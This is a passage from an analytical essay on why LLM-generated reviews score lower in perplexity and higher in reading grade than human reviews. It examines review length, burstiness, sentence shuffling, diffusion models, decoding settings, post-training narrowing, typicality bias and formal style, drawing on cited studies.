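The flagged reviews could have scored 6 percent higher because they were shorter, at a little over half the length of the others. A typical flagged review has roughly 50 tokens, which is in the range where Wang and colleagues found high and unstable perplexity scores. Length alone would explain the difference if doubling the length of a review lowered its perplexity by about 6.5 percent.

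Other research suggests that the effect of length is at least that large. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that a model's prediction error falls steadily over the course of a text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) found that in Wikipedia articles, the part of the uncertainty about the next token that depends on context shrank by about 17 percent each time the preceding text doubled in length.

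In the Yelp data, the logarithm of the unflagged reviews' average perplexity is 4.37. If only a tenth of that depended on context, doubling the length would reduce the logarithm by about 0.07 and lower the perplexity by 7 percent, which would already be enough. The share that depends on context is probably much larger, though reviews may not behave exactly like encyclopedia articles.

The two Yelp collections provide a second check because Gambetti and Han measured perplexity with GPT-Neo 125M in both. The elite reviews from 2024 were nearly twice as long as the unflagged reviews from 2023, and their perplexity was 29 percent lower. If length explained the whole difference, human reviews as short as the flagged ones would average about 109. That is far above the flagged reviews' 83.38 and close to the 116 needed for the misclassification argument.

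The comparison is crude because Elite users may write more conventionally than other customers, and because Gambetti and Han had removed emoji and other special characters, which can be hard to predict, from the 2024 texts. Many short reviews are also formulaic, and "Great food, great service" would be easy for any model to predict. Still, the classifier probably flagged many short human reviews, and their short length probably raised their perplexity. Misclassification and length would then together explain the result, even if GPT-3's own text is no less predictable than people's. Comparing flagged and unflagged reviews of equal length would test this.

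The decline at higher cutoffs is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gambetti and Han measured perplexity with GPT-Neo 125M and built their classifier by training the same model further. The two networks share most of what they learned, so the classifier may have been most confident about reviews that the original model could easily predict. Average perplexity would then fall as the cutoff rose, even if people had written every review.

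### Variation from sentence to sentence

A single perplexity score for a whole review doesn't show how much predictability varies from sentence to sentence. For example, two reviews might each have three sentences of equal length, with perplexities of 20, 25 and 30 in the first and 5, 25 and 120 in the second. Both reviews have an overall perplexity of 24.7, but the second combines a very predictable sentence with a quite unexpected one. This variation is called burstiness. Measured as the standard deviation of the sentence scores, it is about 4 in the first review and 50 in the second. Makers of detection software expect human writing to be burstier than LLM writing.

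Burstiness has other meanings. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that it often refers to how occurrences of a particular word cluster in a text, and that in AI detection it can mean variation in the length and structure of sentences. That study measures burstiness as the standard deviation of sentence length divided by the average length. Tarım and Onan (2025), in *Can You Detect the Difference?*, define it as the variance of sentence perplexities but then calculate the same length-based ratio. The two measures can give different results. A review of three ten-word sentences has no variation in length, but one sentence could still be far more surprising than the others.

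Burstiness is hard to measure in reviews. The 25 real Amazon reviews in the experiment by Meng and colleagues averaged about three sentences, and a standard deviation based on three numbers is very unreliable. A ten-word sentence is also too short to give a stable score. The result also depends on whether the scoring model has the earlier sentences as context; the sentence about Nero scored 188 one way and 40 the other. Gambetti and Han's standard deviations of 41.43 and 11.31 describe differences between whole reviews, so they don't measure burstiness.

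### Shuffling the sentences

Perplexity can also show how much a text depends on the order of its sentences. If each sentence builds on the one before, rearranging them should make the text harder to predict. In the kettle review, the "it" in "so I returned it" refers to the kettle mentioned earlier, and would refer to nothing if that sentence came first.

In their 2023 study, Gambetti and Han measured a review's coherence by rearranging its sentences in every possible order and averaging how much the GPT-Neo score increased over the original. They used at most five sentences from each review, which can be arranged in 120 ways, because the number of orders grows so quickly with each added sentence.

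Shuffling raised perplexity by an average of 21.20 points for the flagged reviews and 25.31 points for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (margin of error about ±4.4 points), so the flagged reviews may have been about as coherent as the others or noticeably less coherent.

Gambetti and Han don't make clear whether they subtracted the score of the full review or the score of only the sentences they had sampled. If they used the full review, shuffled versions of long reviews would have scored higher partly because they were shorter than the originals, and this would have affected the unflagged reviews more.

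In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) built a detection method on the same idea. They expected shuffling to disrupt machine-written text more than human text, on the theory that LLMs connect neighboring sentences smoothly but don't plan the whole text. They tested the method on RAID, whose reviews are about films, and used GPT-Neo 2.7B, a larger version of Gambetti and Han's scoring model. The table gives their results for reviews, combined across RAID's 11 text generators.

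| Perplexity of film reviews | Machine-written | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Original, average | 5.21 | 20.45 |
| Original, median | 4.95 | 17.84 |
| Shuffled, average | 8.17 | 39.05 |
| Shuffled, median | 6.44 | 20.75 |
| Increase in points, average | 2.96 | 18.61 |
| Increase in points, median | 1.27 | 2.45 |
| Shuffled score ÷ original score, median | 1.24 | 1.14 |

Before shuffling, the machine-written reviews were about four times as predictable as the human ones. Scoring with GPT-2 gave a similar result, with an average perplexity of 5.99 for the machine-written reviews and 23.56 for the human ones. This gap is much wider than the one for GPT-4-Turbo's restaurant reviews, and repetition is probably one reason. RAID includes several older models and some text generated by always choosing the most likely token, which can make a model repeat itself. A standard compression program, which stores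 repeated passages only once, shrank the machine-written reviews to about a sixth of their original size and the human ones to a little over a third. In the overall RAID scores from GPT-2 XL, the perplexity of GPT-4's text was 37 percent below that of human text, close to the 31 percent for GPT-4-Turbo on Yelp.

The results after shuffling are less clear. La Cava and Tagarelli found the pattern they expected in most genres, but reviews were an exception on some measures. On average, shuffling raised perplexity by far more points in human reviews than in machine-written ones. When they compared human reviews with GPT-3's alone, the average ratio of shuffled to original perplexity didn't differ significantly. A rank-based test, which extreme scores hardly affect, did show a clear difference. Its effect size means that if one human review and one GPT-3 review are picked at random, GPT-3's has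 the larger proportional increase about 80 percent of the time.

The averages and ranks disagree because a few human reviews have enormous scores, one of them above 4,000 after shuffling. The shuffling procedure may have caused these scores. La Cava and Tagarelli normally rearranged the sentences within each paragraph, but when a paragraph had only one sentence, they scrambled its words. About one human review in 80 was a single sentence. A long review without periods also counts as one sentence, so scrambling would have turned it into gibberish. If these single-sentence reviews gained about 1,300 points each, they would account for almost the whole difference between the average and median increases for human reviews.

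The same rule may have exaggerated the effect on machine-written text. RAID stores every human text as a single paragraph, while most of its machine-written texts have several. The more one-sentence paragraphs a model wrote, the more often its words were scrambled. The next table shows GPT-3's paragraphs and the rank test result for each genre, with effect sizes converted into percentages of pairs.

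| Genre | Paragraphs per GPT-3 text | Sentences per paragraph | Pairs in which GPT-3's text had the larger proportional increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 9.6 | 1.1 | Over 99% |
| Recipes | 12.8 | 2.1 | 98% |
| Poetry | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94% |
| Books | 2.9 | 3.1 | 86% |
| Reddit posts | 3.0 | 3.2 | 85% |
| Wikipedia | 5.1 | 2.5 | 84% |
| Reviews | 2.4 | 3.3 | 80% |
| Scientific abstracts | 1.1 | 4.8 | 50% |

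The effect is almost total in news, where nearly every paragraph GPT-3 wrote was a single sentence. It disappears in abstracts, where both GPT-3 and people usually wrote one paragraph. This strongly suggests that much of the effect comes from layout. Layout may not explain all of it, because with GPT-2 as the scoring model, GPT-3's abstracts still had the larger increase in about 70 percent of pairs. For reviews, removing the paragraph breaks from the machine-written texts before shuffling would show how much of the 80 percent is due to sentence order.

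### Diffusion language models

All the machine-written text so far came from models that write one token at a time and can't change earlier tokens. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once, using the text on both sides of each blank. It keeps the most probable predictions, turns the rest back into blanks, and repeats until the text is complete.

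Tarım and Onan compared LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, with LLaMA 7B, which writes from left to right. They used 500 scientific abstracts, not reviews. Each model rephrased the abstracts and, in a separate task, wrote new ones from the titles alone. They used GPT-2 to measure perplexity.

| Average perplexity | Human abstracts | LLaMA | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the abstract | 43.03 | 18.37 | 44.62 |
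| Writing from the title | 43.03 | 25.27 | 17.26 |

Tarım and Onan conclude that diffusion text closely resembles human text in perplexity and burstiness. Their figures support this only for perplexity in the rephrasing task. When LLaDA wrote from a title, its text was the most predictable of all.

LLaDA's sentence lengths also differed from those of the human abstracts. Tarım and Onan's burstiness ratio was 0.334 for the human abstracts. LLaDA scored 0.251 when rephrasing and 0.184 when writing from titles, while LLaMA scored 0.244 and 0.307. Their table marks the difference between the originals and LLaDA's rephrased versions as not significant, but with 500 texts in each group, a burstiness gap this large could hardly have arisen by chance, so the label can apply only to perplexity.

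LLaDA may have matched human perplexity in the rephrasing task because it kept more of the human wording. Its rephrased abstracts shared considerably more words and phrases with the originals than LLaMA's did. A model that edits lightly keeps many of the author's surprising word choices, whatever method it uses to generate text. A customer's review could likewise keep its high perplexity after light editing by an ordinary chatbot.

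The settings also limit what the comparison can show about diffusion. Tarım and Onan ran both models at a temperature of zero, which makes LLaMA's text more predictable than it would be in normal use. They gave LLaDA 128 steps to fill 128 blanks, so it filled about one per step. LLaDA also generated text in successive blocks of 32 tokens, which made its method closer to LLaMA's left-to-right writing than the general description of diffusion suggests.

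## How training and decoding make text predictable

Developers train LLMs to predict the next token, which means minimizing the perplexity of text that people wrote. Gambetti and Han use this to explain the low perplexity of LLM-generated text in both of their papers, and in the 2023 paper they add that LLMs are more likely to produce common words than rare ones. But low perplexity in generated text doesn't follow from this training, which sets no target for the text that the model will write later.

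### What training minimizes

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of mostly human text. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training program checks which token came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If a customer wrote "the soup was bland" and the model gave "bland" a probability of 5 percent, the loss is 3.00. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the probability of "bland" rises in this context. If it rises to 6 percent, the loss falls to 2.81. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so minimizing one also minimizes the other.

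This objective penalizes a model for being too sure of the most common word. Suppose that after "the food was", 60 percent of customers write "good", 30 percent write "great" and 10 percent write "cold". A model that gives exactly these probabilities has a perplexity of 2.45 on the customers' text. A model that gives "good" 90 percent and the other words 5 percent each would write much more predictable reviews, with a perplexity of 1.48 when measured with its own probabilities. But its perplexity on the customers' text would be 3.53, so further training would push it toward 60, 30 and 10.

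*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula. If *p* stands for the true probabilities of human text and *q* for the model's, then

Average loss = H(*p*) + D(*p* ‖ *q*)

H(*p*) is the entropy of human text, the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from the difference between *q* and *p*. Training can reduce only D. If D reached zero, the model's probabilities would match the human ones, and text sampled from them without adjustment would be as varied as human text and have the same average perplexity under any scoring model.

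### Base models without adjustment

Real models fall short of this ideal, but their errors tend to make text less predictable. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied base models, which have had only pretraining. They had models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles, short stories and computer programs. They then compared the entropy of each model's output with its loss on human text. The two are equal in a well-calibrated model. The entropy was well above the loss, and the gap widened as the output grew longer.

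Accumulating errors probably cause this. During training, the model predicts each token from text that a person wrote, but during generation it continues from its own output. Its vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens whose tiny probabilities add up, so the selection procedure eventually picks one that doesn't fit. The model then has to continue from a passage unlike those it was trained on, which makes its next predictions less certain and another odd choice more likely.

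Larger models had almost the same problem in articles and stories. At the rate of improvement that Cao and colleagues consider typical, reducing the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported the same upward drift for GPT-2 and for an older kind of neural network.

Errors have little time to build up in a 40-token review, so the effect should be smaller than in the passages of up to 1,024 tokens that Cao and colleagues used. Even so, the effect makes text less predictable, whereas the usual explanation is that next-token training on human text makes LLM reviews more predictable. Something other than that training must make them predictable.

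### Decoding

One cause of predictable text is decoding, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Before the pick, the program adjusts the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1 ÷ *T*, where *T* is the temperature, and then dividing by the total so that they add up to 1 again. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their total of 0.46 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

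Top-p sampling removes the unlikely tokens instead. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and rescales those probabilities. With *p* set to 0.9, "good" and "great" reach the limit, so "cold" drops out and the other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The number of tokens kept depends on the context. After "thank" the group might contain only "you", while after "we ordered the" it might contain hundreds of dishes.

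The last column of the table shows how predictable the chosen words are, on average, according to the model's original probabilities.

| Decoding | "good" | "great" | "cold" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment (temperature 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.45 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 2.19 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
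| Temperature 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 1.78 |
| Always the most likely word | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |

In this example, the temperatures Gambetti and Han used for GPT-3 (0.3 to 0.7) would alone reduce perplexity by 11 to 27 percent.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured how the decoding method affects longer text, keeping everything else the same. They gave GPT-2 Large, a base model, the openings of web pages and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method. They then scored the results with the same model.

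| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 1.50 |
| Only the 40 most likely tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 |
| Only the 40 most likely tokens | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 |
| Written by people | 12.38 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 13.13 |
| No adjustment | 22.73 |

The perplexity of GPT-2's text ranged from an eighth of that of human text to nearly twice as much, depending on the decoding method. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 moved it from above the human value to below it. Text sampled at temperature 1 also slightly overused rare words, so GPT-2 had no built-in bias toward common ones.

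Repetition accounts for some of the lowest scores. When the program always picked the most likely token, the repetition rate was 74 percent, compared with 0.3 percent in human text. Each repeat of a phrase makes the next repeat more likely, so looping text soon becomes almost perfectly predictable. A short review by a current chatbot is unlikely to loop like this, which is one reason not to apply these figures directly to reviews.

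Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text isn't the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. A diner has no reason to say that the restaurant served food, and is more likely to mention whatever was unusual about the meal. Their experiment did not test this conjecture.

Decoding methods that make text more predictable also make the model worse at predicting human text, the task it was trained for. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to as little as 0.8, the entropy of the output fell but the loss on human text rose. If training to minimize perplexity made output predictable, both should have fallen.

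### Post-training

A base model continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. They then use preference optimization to make the model more likely to give answers that people or automated judges prefer. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

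Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much this narrows a model's choices. They used the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the model's perplexity on its own output. A branching factor of 3 means that the model is as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on news writing, stories, exam questions and other tasks, both at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

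Post-training cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. The drop was largest in the first few tokens of an answer, where the branching factor fell in some cases from about 12 to 1.2. Model size, model generation and the amount of detail in the prompt had smaller effects.

The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer grew longer, even in base models, whereas Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises. The decoding settings may explain the disagreement. The branching factor was measured with a top-p of 0.9, which removes the unlikely tokens that seem to make a base model's later text less predictable, while Cao and colleagues sampled from the full set of tokens.

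Decoding settings make less difference to a post-trained model because it has so few likely options left for the next word. On science and mathematics exam questions, Yang and colleagues compared a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 with no adjustment. Without the adjustment, the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0 to 63.5 percent, while that of the post-trained version fell only from 78.5 to 75.9 percent. The very wide range that Holtzman and colleagues found for GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to how much temperature changes a chatbot's text.

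*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) provides a more extreme example. When prompted to choose at random among equally likely options, post-trained models gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls. In some cases the preferred option led by more than 14 on the logarithmic scale that models use internally, or odds of over a million to one. A temperature of 2 would halve that lead but still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

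Cao and colleagues found that post-training reduced entropy and increased the loss on human text, as lowering the temperature does. After the main stage of training, the largest models had entropy above their loss, so their output was less predictable than it should have been. Post-training brought their entropy below the loss, which made their output too predictable.

### Which stage has the largest effect

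The effect of each stage varies by model. Yang and colleagues had OLMo 2, whose developers published a copy of the model after every stage, write stories. In the 7-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42 percent and DPO by 21 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 15 percent and DPO by 26 percent. In a third model, from another group of developers, SFT lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO lowered it only slightly further, to 2.17.

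SFT uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, so the large effect it can have probably comes from the difference in training text. Pretraining text comes from millions of people and includes their arguments and typing errors, while the example answers for SFT are usually careful and similar in style. A model that matched those answers perfectly would be as predictable as they are, which is probably more predictable than customers' reviews.

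This would also explain why SFT doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared how varied models' outputs were with how varied the data they were supposed to match was. The outputs varied too little or too much, depending on the model and the dataset, and fine-tuning could bring them closer to the target in both cases. A company that fine-tuned a model on unedited customer reviews might therefore get output about as unpredictable as the reviews.

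The evidence on preference optimization points more consistently toward less variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes it as shrinking diversity, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data and methods, attributes this to training objectives that concentrate probability on a narrow set of preferred answers. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* instead proposes that the model's internal states become confined to a small region as it generates text. If that is right, changing token probabilities during decoding would not reliably restore variety.

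### Typicality bias

LLM text can lack variety without having low perplexity under a separate scoring model. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) prints three stories that an LLM wrote from the same opening, "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. A reader of the first two could predict the start of the third. But a scoring model such as GPT-Neo has not processed the other stories, so it would probably assign the name "Elara" a low probability every time. The text will be predictable to the scoring model only if post-training favors wording that is common in general.

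Zhang and colleagues argue that it does, because people who rate answers prefer familiar and easily read text. They call this typicality bias, and write the rating of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*true(*x*, *y*) + α log π(*y* | *x*) + noise

Here *r*true is how good the answer really is, π is the probability a base model assigns it, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher rating.

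To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that people generally rated the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

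The usual form of preference training looks for a model that earns high ratings without moving too far from the starting model. A number called β sets the penalty for moving away. The best solution is

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π(*y* | *x*)^γ × exp(*r*true(*x*, *y*) ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

Answers of equal quality have the same second factor, so only the first affects their relative probabilities. Raising probabilities to the power γ is the same as setting the temperature to 1 ÷ γ. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, equivalent to a temperature of 0.5. Three equally good restaurant reviews with base-model probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would then have probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after training.

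This change applies to whole answers, while the decoding setting applies to one token at a time. It is also part of the model, so the output is narrower even at a temperature of 1. Reviews should be especially prone to this narrowing, because thousands of different reviews of the same meal would be equally acceptable.

Some of what Zhang and colleagues measured as typicality bias, a preference for typical text, could be a preference for good writing. They compared answers of equal correctness, but one answer may still have been clearer or better organized than the other, and a base model may give clear writing a higher probability.

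The bias also can't directly explain what happens during SFT, which doesn't use preference ratings. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, write poems, and scored how much the poems differed in meaning on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. The score was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after SFT, and 10.8 percent after DPO. About 70 percent of the total drop came during SFT.

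### The prompt

A prompt for a review usually supplies only a few facts, such as the restaurant's name and a star rating, and the model fills in the rest. Such a short prompt produces generic text only if decoding or post-training has already made the model favor the most typical details. A perfect model of human reviews, sampled without adjustment, would generate details such as a talkative owner or an $8 dumpling plate as often as customers mention them. Those details would be false, but no more predictable than real ones.

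In experiments, adding information to the prompt has had mixed effects on predictability. Yang and colleagues expected more detailed prompts to lower the branching factor by leaving the model less to decide, but in some tasks the added detail raised it. In Tarım and Onan's test, prompting with a full abstract rather than a title alone made LLaMA's text more predictable but LLaDA's less predictable.

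Unexpected information seems to make a model's output less predictable. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave models a plan followed by a message about its progress. The branching factor for the next step was higher when the message reported that something had ruined part of the plan than when everything had gone as expected, though the difference was smaller in models with heavier post-training. By analogy, a customer's notes about a flooded bathroom might produce a less predictable hotel review than a four-star rating alone, but no one has measured this.

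The form of the request also affects variety. Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the lost variety by asking for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability, a method they call verbalized sampling. With it, Tulu 3 after DPO scored about 30 percent for variety, nearly three times its score with an ordinary request. Their explanation is that the most typical response to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one well-known joke, whereas a request for five jokes with probabilities most typically gets a varied list.

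For jokes, asking for a list may increase variety more than asking for probabilities does. When people rated the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, single requests averaged 1.83, plain requests for five jokes averaged 2.93, and requests for five jokes with probabilities averaged 3.01. For poems and stories, most of the improvement came only when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

These tests measured differences between texts, not perplexity, and none of them used reviews. The closest evidence from reviews comes from Ziv and colleagues, who found that fully generated hotel reviews resembled one another more than the versions edited from guests' drafts did. That fits the idea that details from a customer make reviews less alike, but they did not measure perplexity either.

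### Similarity between the writer and the scoring model

Perplexity also depends on how closely the scoring model's probabilities match the writer's. If *q* stands for the probabilities of the model that wrote a text, after decoding, and *s* for those of the scoring model, then on average

log(perplexity) = H(*q*) + D(*q* ‖ *s*)

H(*q*) is the writer's unpredictability, which decoding and post-training reduce. D(*q* ‖ *s*) is the amount added by the mismatch between the writer and the scoring model. The same formula applies to human text, with *p* in place of *q*. A machine-written text can therefore have lower perplexity than a human one even when the two writers are equally unpredictable, if the scoring model is more like the machine than the human.

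This effect can be large. In the *RAID* scores given earlier, GPT-2's text had a perplexity 62 percent below that of human text when GPT-2 XL scored its own writing, but only 8 percent below when LLaMA 7B scored it.

LLM text can also have lower perplexity than human text when the scoring model didn't write it. *Detecting the Machine* used several small, older models to score answers to questions, and with each model, the median perplexity of LLM answers was between 0.24 and 0.45 times that of human answers. But those models have a lot in common with each other and with later LLMs, since developers trained them all on large collections of web text with the same objective.

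Customers' reviews may also be a poor match for such scoring models. Misspellings, missing spaces and local slang receive low probabilities, which increases the mismatch term for human reviews. Part of the difference in perplexity would then come from how customers type rather than from anything special about LLM text. Correcting the spelling in the human reviews and scoring them again would show how large this part is.

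### Likely causes in the Yelp reviews

Some of these causes are less likely than others for GPT-4-Turbo's restaurant reviews. Gambetti and Han left temperature and top-p at their default values. OpenAI's default for both is 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so decoding probably contributed little. Every prompt contained a full customer review, so a lack of facts is also unlikely to be the main reason, although GPT-4-Turbo may have dropped some details. GPT-4-Turbo also did not score its own text, since the scoring model, GPT-Neo, came from a different developer.

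That leaves post-training as the most likely main cause, though typing errors and slang in the human reviews may also contribute. This is a conclusion by elimination, because the studies that isolate post-training used poems, stories, news and exam questions rather than reviews, and OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4-Turbo for comparison.

The low temperatures used to generate the GPT-3 reviews in 2023 should have made the text more predictable, but Gambetti and Han did not report its perplexity.

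Researchers could use existing data to test how post-training affects reviews. According to *WaveDetect*, RAID draws on a set of 1,143 human reviews and includes text from base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, MPT-30B and Cohere's model. Some of that text was sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit. Comparing the two versions of each model on reviews sampled this way would largely remove the effect of decoding, and repeating the comparison with several scoring models would show how much the result depends on the choice of scorer.

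## Why predictable reviews can be harder to read

GPT-4-Turbo's restaurant reviews had lower perplexity than the elite users' reviews, yet their reading level was more than five school grades higher. This seems odd because people tend to associate predictable writing with simple writing. In 2023, for example, Gambetti and Han expected AI writing to be more repetitive, more predictable and less sophisticated than human writing. If LLMs just used mostly common words, their reviews should be both predictable and easy to read.

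### Long words in stock phrases

A readability formula scores a word by its length or by whether it is missing from a list of familiar words, so the word's score is the same wherever it appears. Perplexity depends on context, so a word that is uncommon in English can still be very likely in a particular place. For example, "expectations" has twelve letters, but hardly any other word follows "exceeded my". Llama 70B wrote "exceeded my expectations" in a review of a television antenna that Xia and colleagues include in their paper.

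Slang is often easy to read but harder to predict, since a short, familiar word can be a surprising choice. The table gives four possible endings for "The staff were friendly and", with probabilities invented for illustration. The perplexity figures treat each word as one token and assume that the first five words alone have a perplexity of 20.

| Last word | Letters | Probability | ARI | Perplexity |
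|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 5 | 10% | 3.6 | 18 |
| accommodating | 13 | 10% | 9.8 | 18 |
| chill | 5 | 0.1% | 3.6 | 38 |
| unpretentious | 13 | 0.1% | 9.8 | 38 |

Replacing "chill" with "accommodating" raises the reading grade by six and cuts the perplexity by more than half. GPT-4-Turbo's reviews also had higher reading grades and lower perplexity than the elite users' reviews.

A long word can also lower perplexity because of how the scoring model splits it. If "accommodating" counts as two tokens, the second is almost certain given the first, and this extra token lowers the sentence's perplexity from 18 to about 12. Longer sentences probably lower perplexity too. The word after a period is often hard to predict because the writer could turn to a new subject, and a text with longer sentences has fewer such points.

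LLMs seem to use stock phrases more than people do. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that "one of the most" appears 2,787 times in the LLM text and 870 times in the human text, a threefold difference if the two collections are about the same size. All four words are easy, but the next word tends to be long, because short English adjectives usually take "-est" ("nicest") while longer ones take "most" ("most memorable").

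The hotel reviews collected by Ziv and colleagues fit this explanation. GPT-4o-mini's fully generated reviews used about a tenth as many distinct words as the guests' reviews, but the average word was longer, and a small vocabulary doesn't lower the reading grade if its words are long.

### The formal style of post-trained models

The best evidence suggests that post-training is why the likely words in GPT-4-Turbo's reviews were so often long. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart and colleagues took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic papers, news, fiction, blogs, podcasts and film scripts. They gave an LLM the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and post-trained versions of two Llama 3 models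 on 66 features of grammar and style.

GPT-4o used several constructions far more often than people did. The examples in the table are invented.

| Construction | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "..., making our visit truly memorable" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That the soup was cold surprised us" | 2.6 times |
| Noun formed from a verb or adjective | "recommendation" | 2.1 times |
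| Two similar words or phrases joined | "friendly and accommodating" | 1.9 times |

Such constructions can raise the reading grade considerably. "The staff were friendly and accommodating, making our visit truly memorable" has an ARI of 11.5. Turning the second half into its own sentence, "They made our visit truly memorable", lowers the ARI of the two sentences together to 7.5.

The base Llama models used these constructions at rates much closer to people's. The larger version of each model was generally no closer to human style than the smaller one. These results suggest that the formal style comes mainly from post-training, rather than from the pretraining text or a lack of ability.

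Post-training also narrows a model's choice of words, as the previous section explained, so it seems to have two separate effects. It concentrates probability on fewer wordings, which lowers perplexity, and it favors formal wordings, which raises the readability grade. One effect can occur without the other. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, the base version of Llama 3 8B repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times in one text, and that text must have been very predictable without being formal.

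The experiment compared models only from before and after all of post-training, so it doesn't show which part is responsible. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that the differences between GPT-4o and the post-trained Llama models could come from the raters' preferences or from training tasks such as summarizing, which calls for dense prose. They didn't study customer reviews or measure reading grade levels.

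Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub described ChatGPT's restaurant reviews as formal and impersonal, according to Schäfer and colleagues, with no personal pronouns unless the prompt asked for them. Pronouns are among the shortest words in English, so leaving them out raises the average word length. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that LLM-written essays also had 50 percent fewer pronouns than people's essays, along with 14 percent more nouns and 33 percent more adjectives. Even when told to make minimal edits, the LLMs cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent.

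If one word in eight is a pronoun and a model replaces half of the pronouns with nouns that are 3.5 letters longer, the average word would become about 0.2 letters longer, which would add roughly one grade to the ARI. The effect is probably smaller in most reviews, since it is hard to describe a meal in the first person without "I" or "we".

The size of the stylistic difference also depends on genre. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found denser vocabulary and more complex syntax in LLM-modified papers, but its statistical model could barely tell the texts apart using such features, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scientific papers are already formal, so post-training can change their style less than it can change the style of reviews.

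### Preferred words

Post-training also makes certain words more frequent. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to continue. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times and "underscore" 4.3 times per million words, while the post-trained model used them 51.4 and 124.9 times. Of the 814 words the post-trained model used significantly more often than the base model, it also used 813 more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

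The size of the increases is less reliable than their direction. Juzek and Ward report a rise of over 8,000 percent for "nuanced", but the base model's text was only 2.3 million words, so the word must have appeared there only once or twice.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text that contains such words. They had the post-trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keyword summaries. They removed versions with notorious AI words such as "delve", scored the rest by how many of the model's favored words they contained, and chose 30 pairs that were similar in length but differed greatly in score. They recruited 400 people, mainly from Africa because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After exclusions, 52.4 percent of the 4,039 remaining ratings favored the version with more of the model's favored words.

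This result is weaker than it looks. The main test treated all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but they tested whether its estimate of 52.4 percent differed from zero rather than from 50 percent, which would mean no preference. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 3 points, so this second analysis doesn't rule out that people had no preference.

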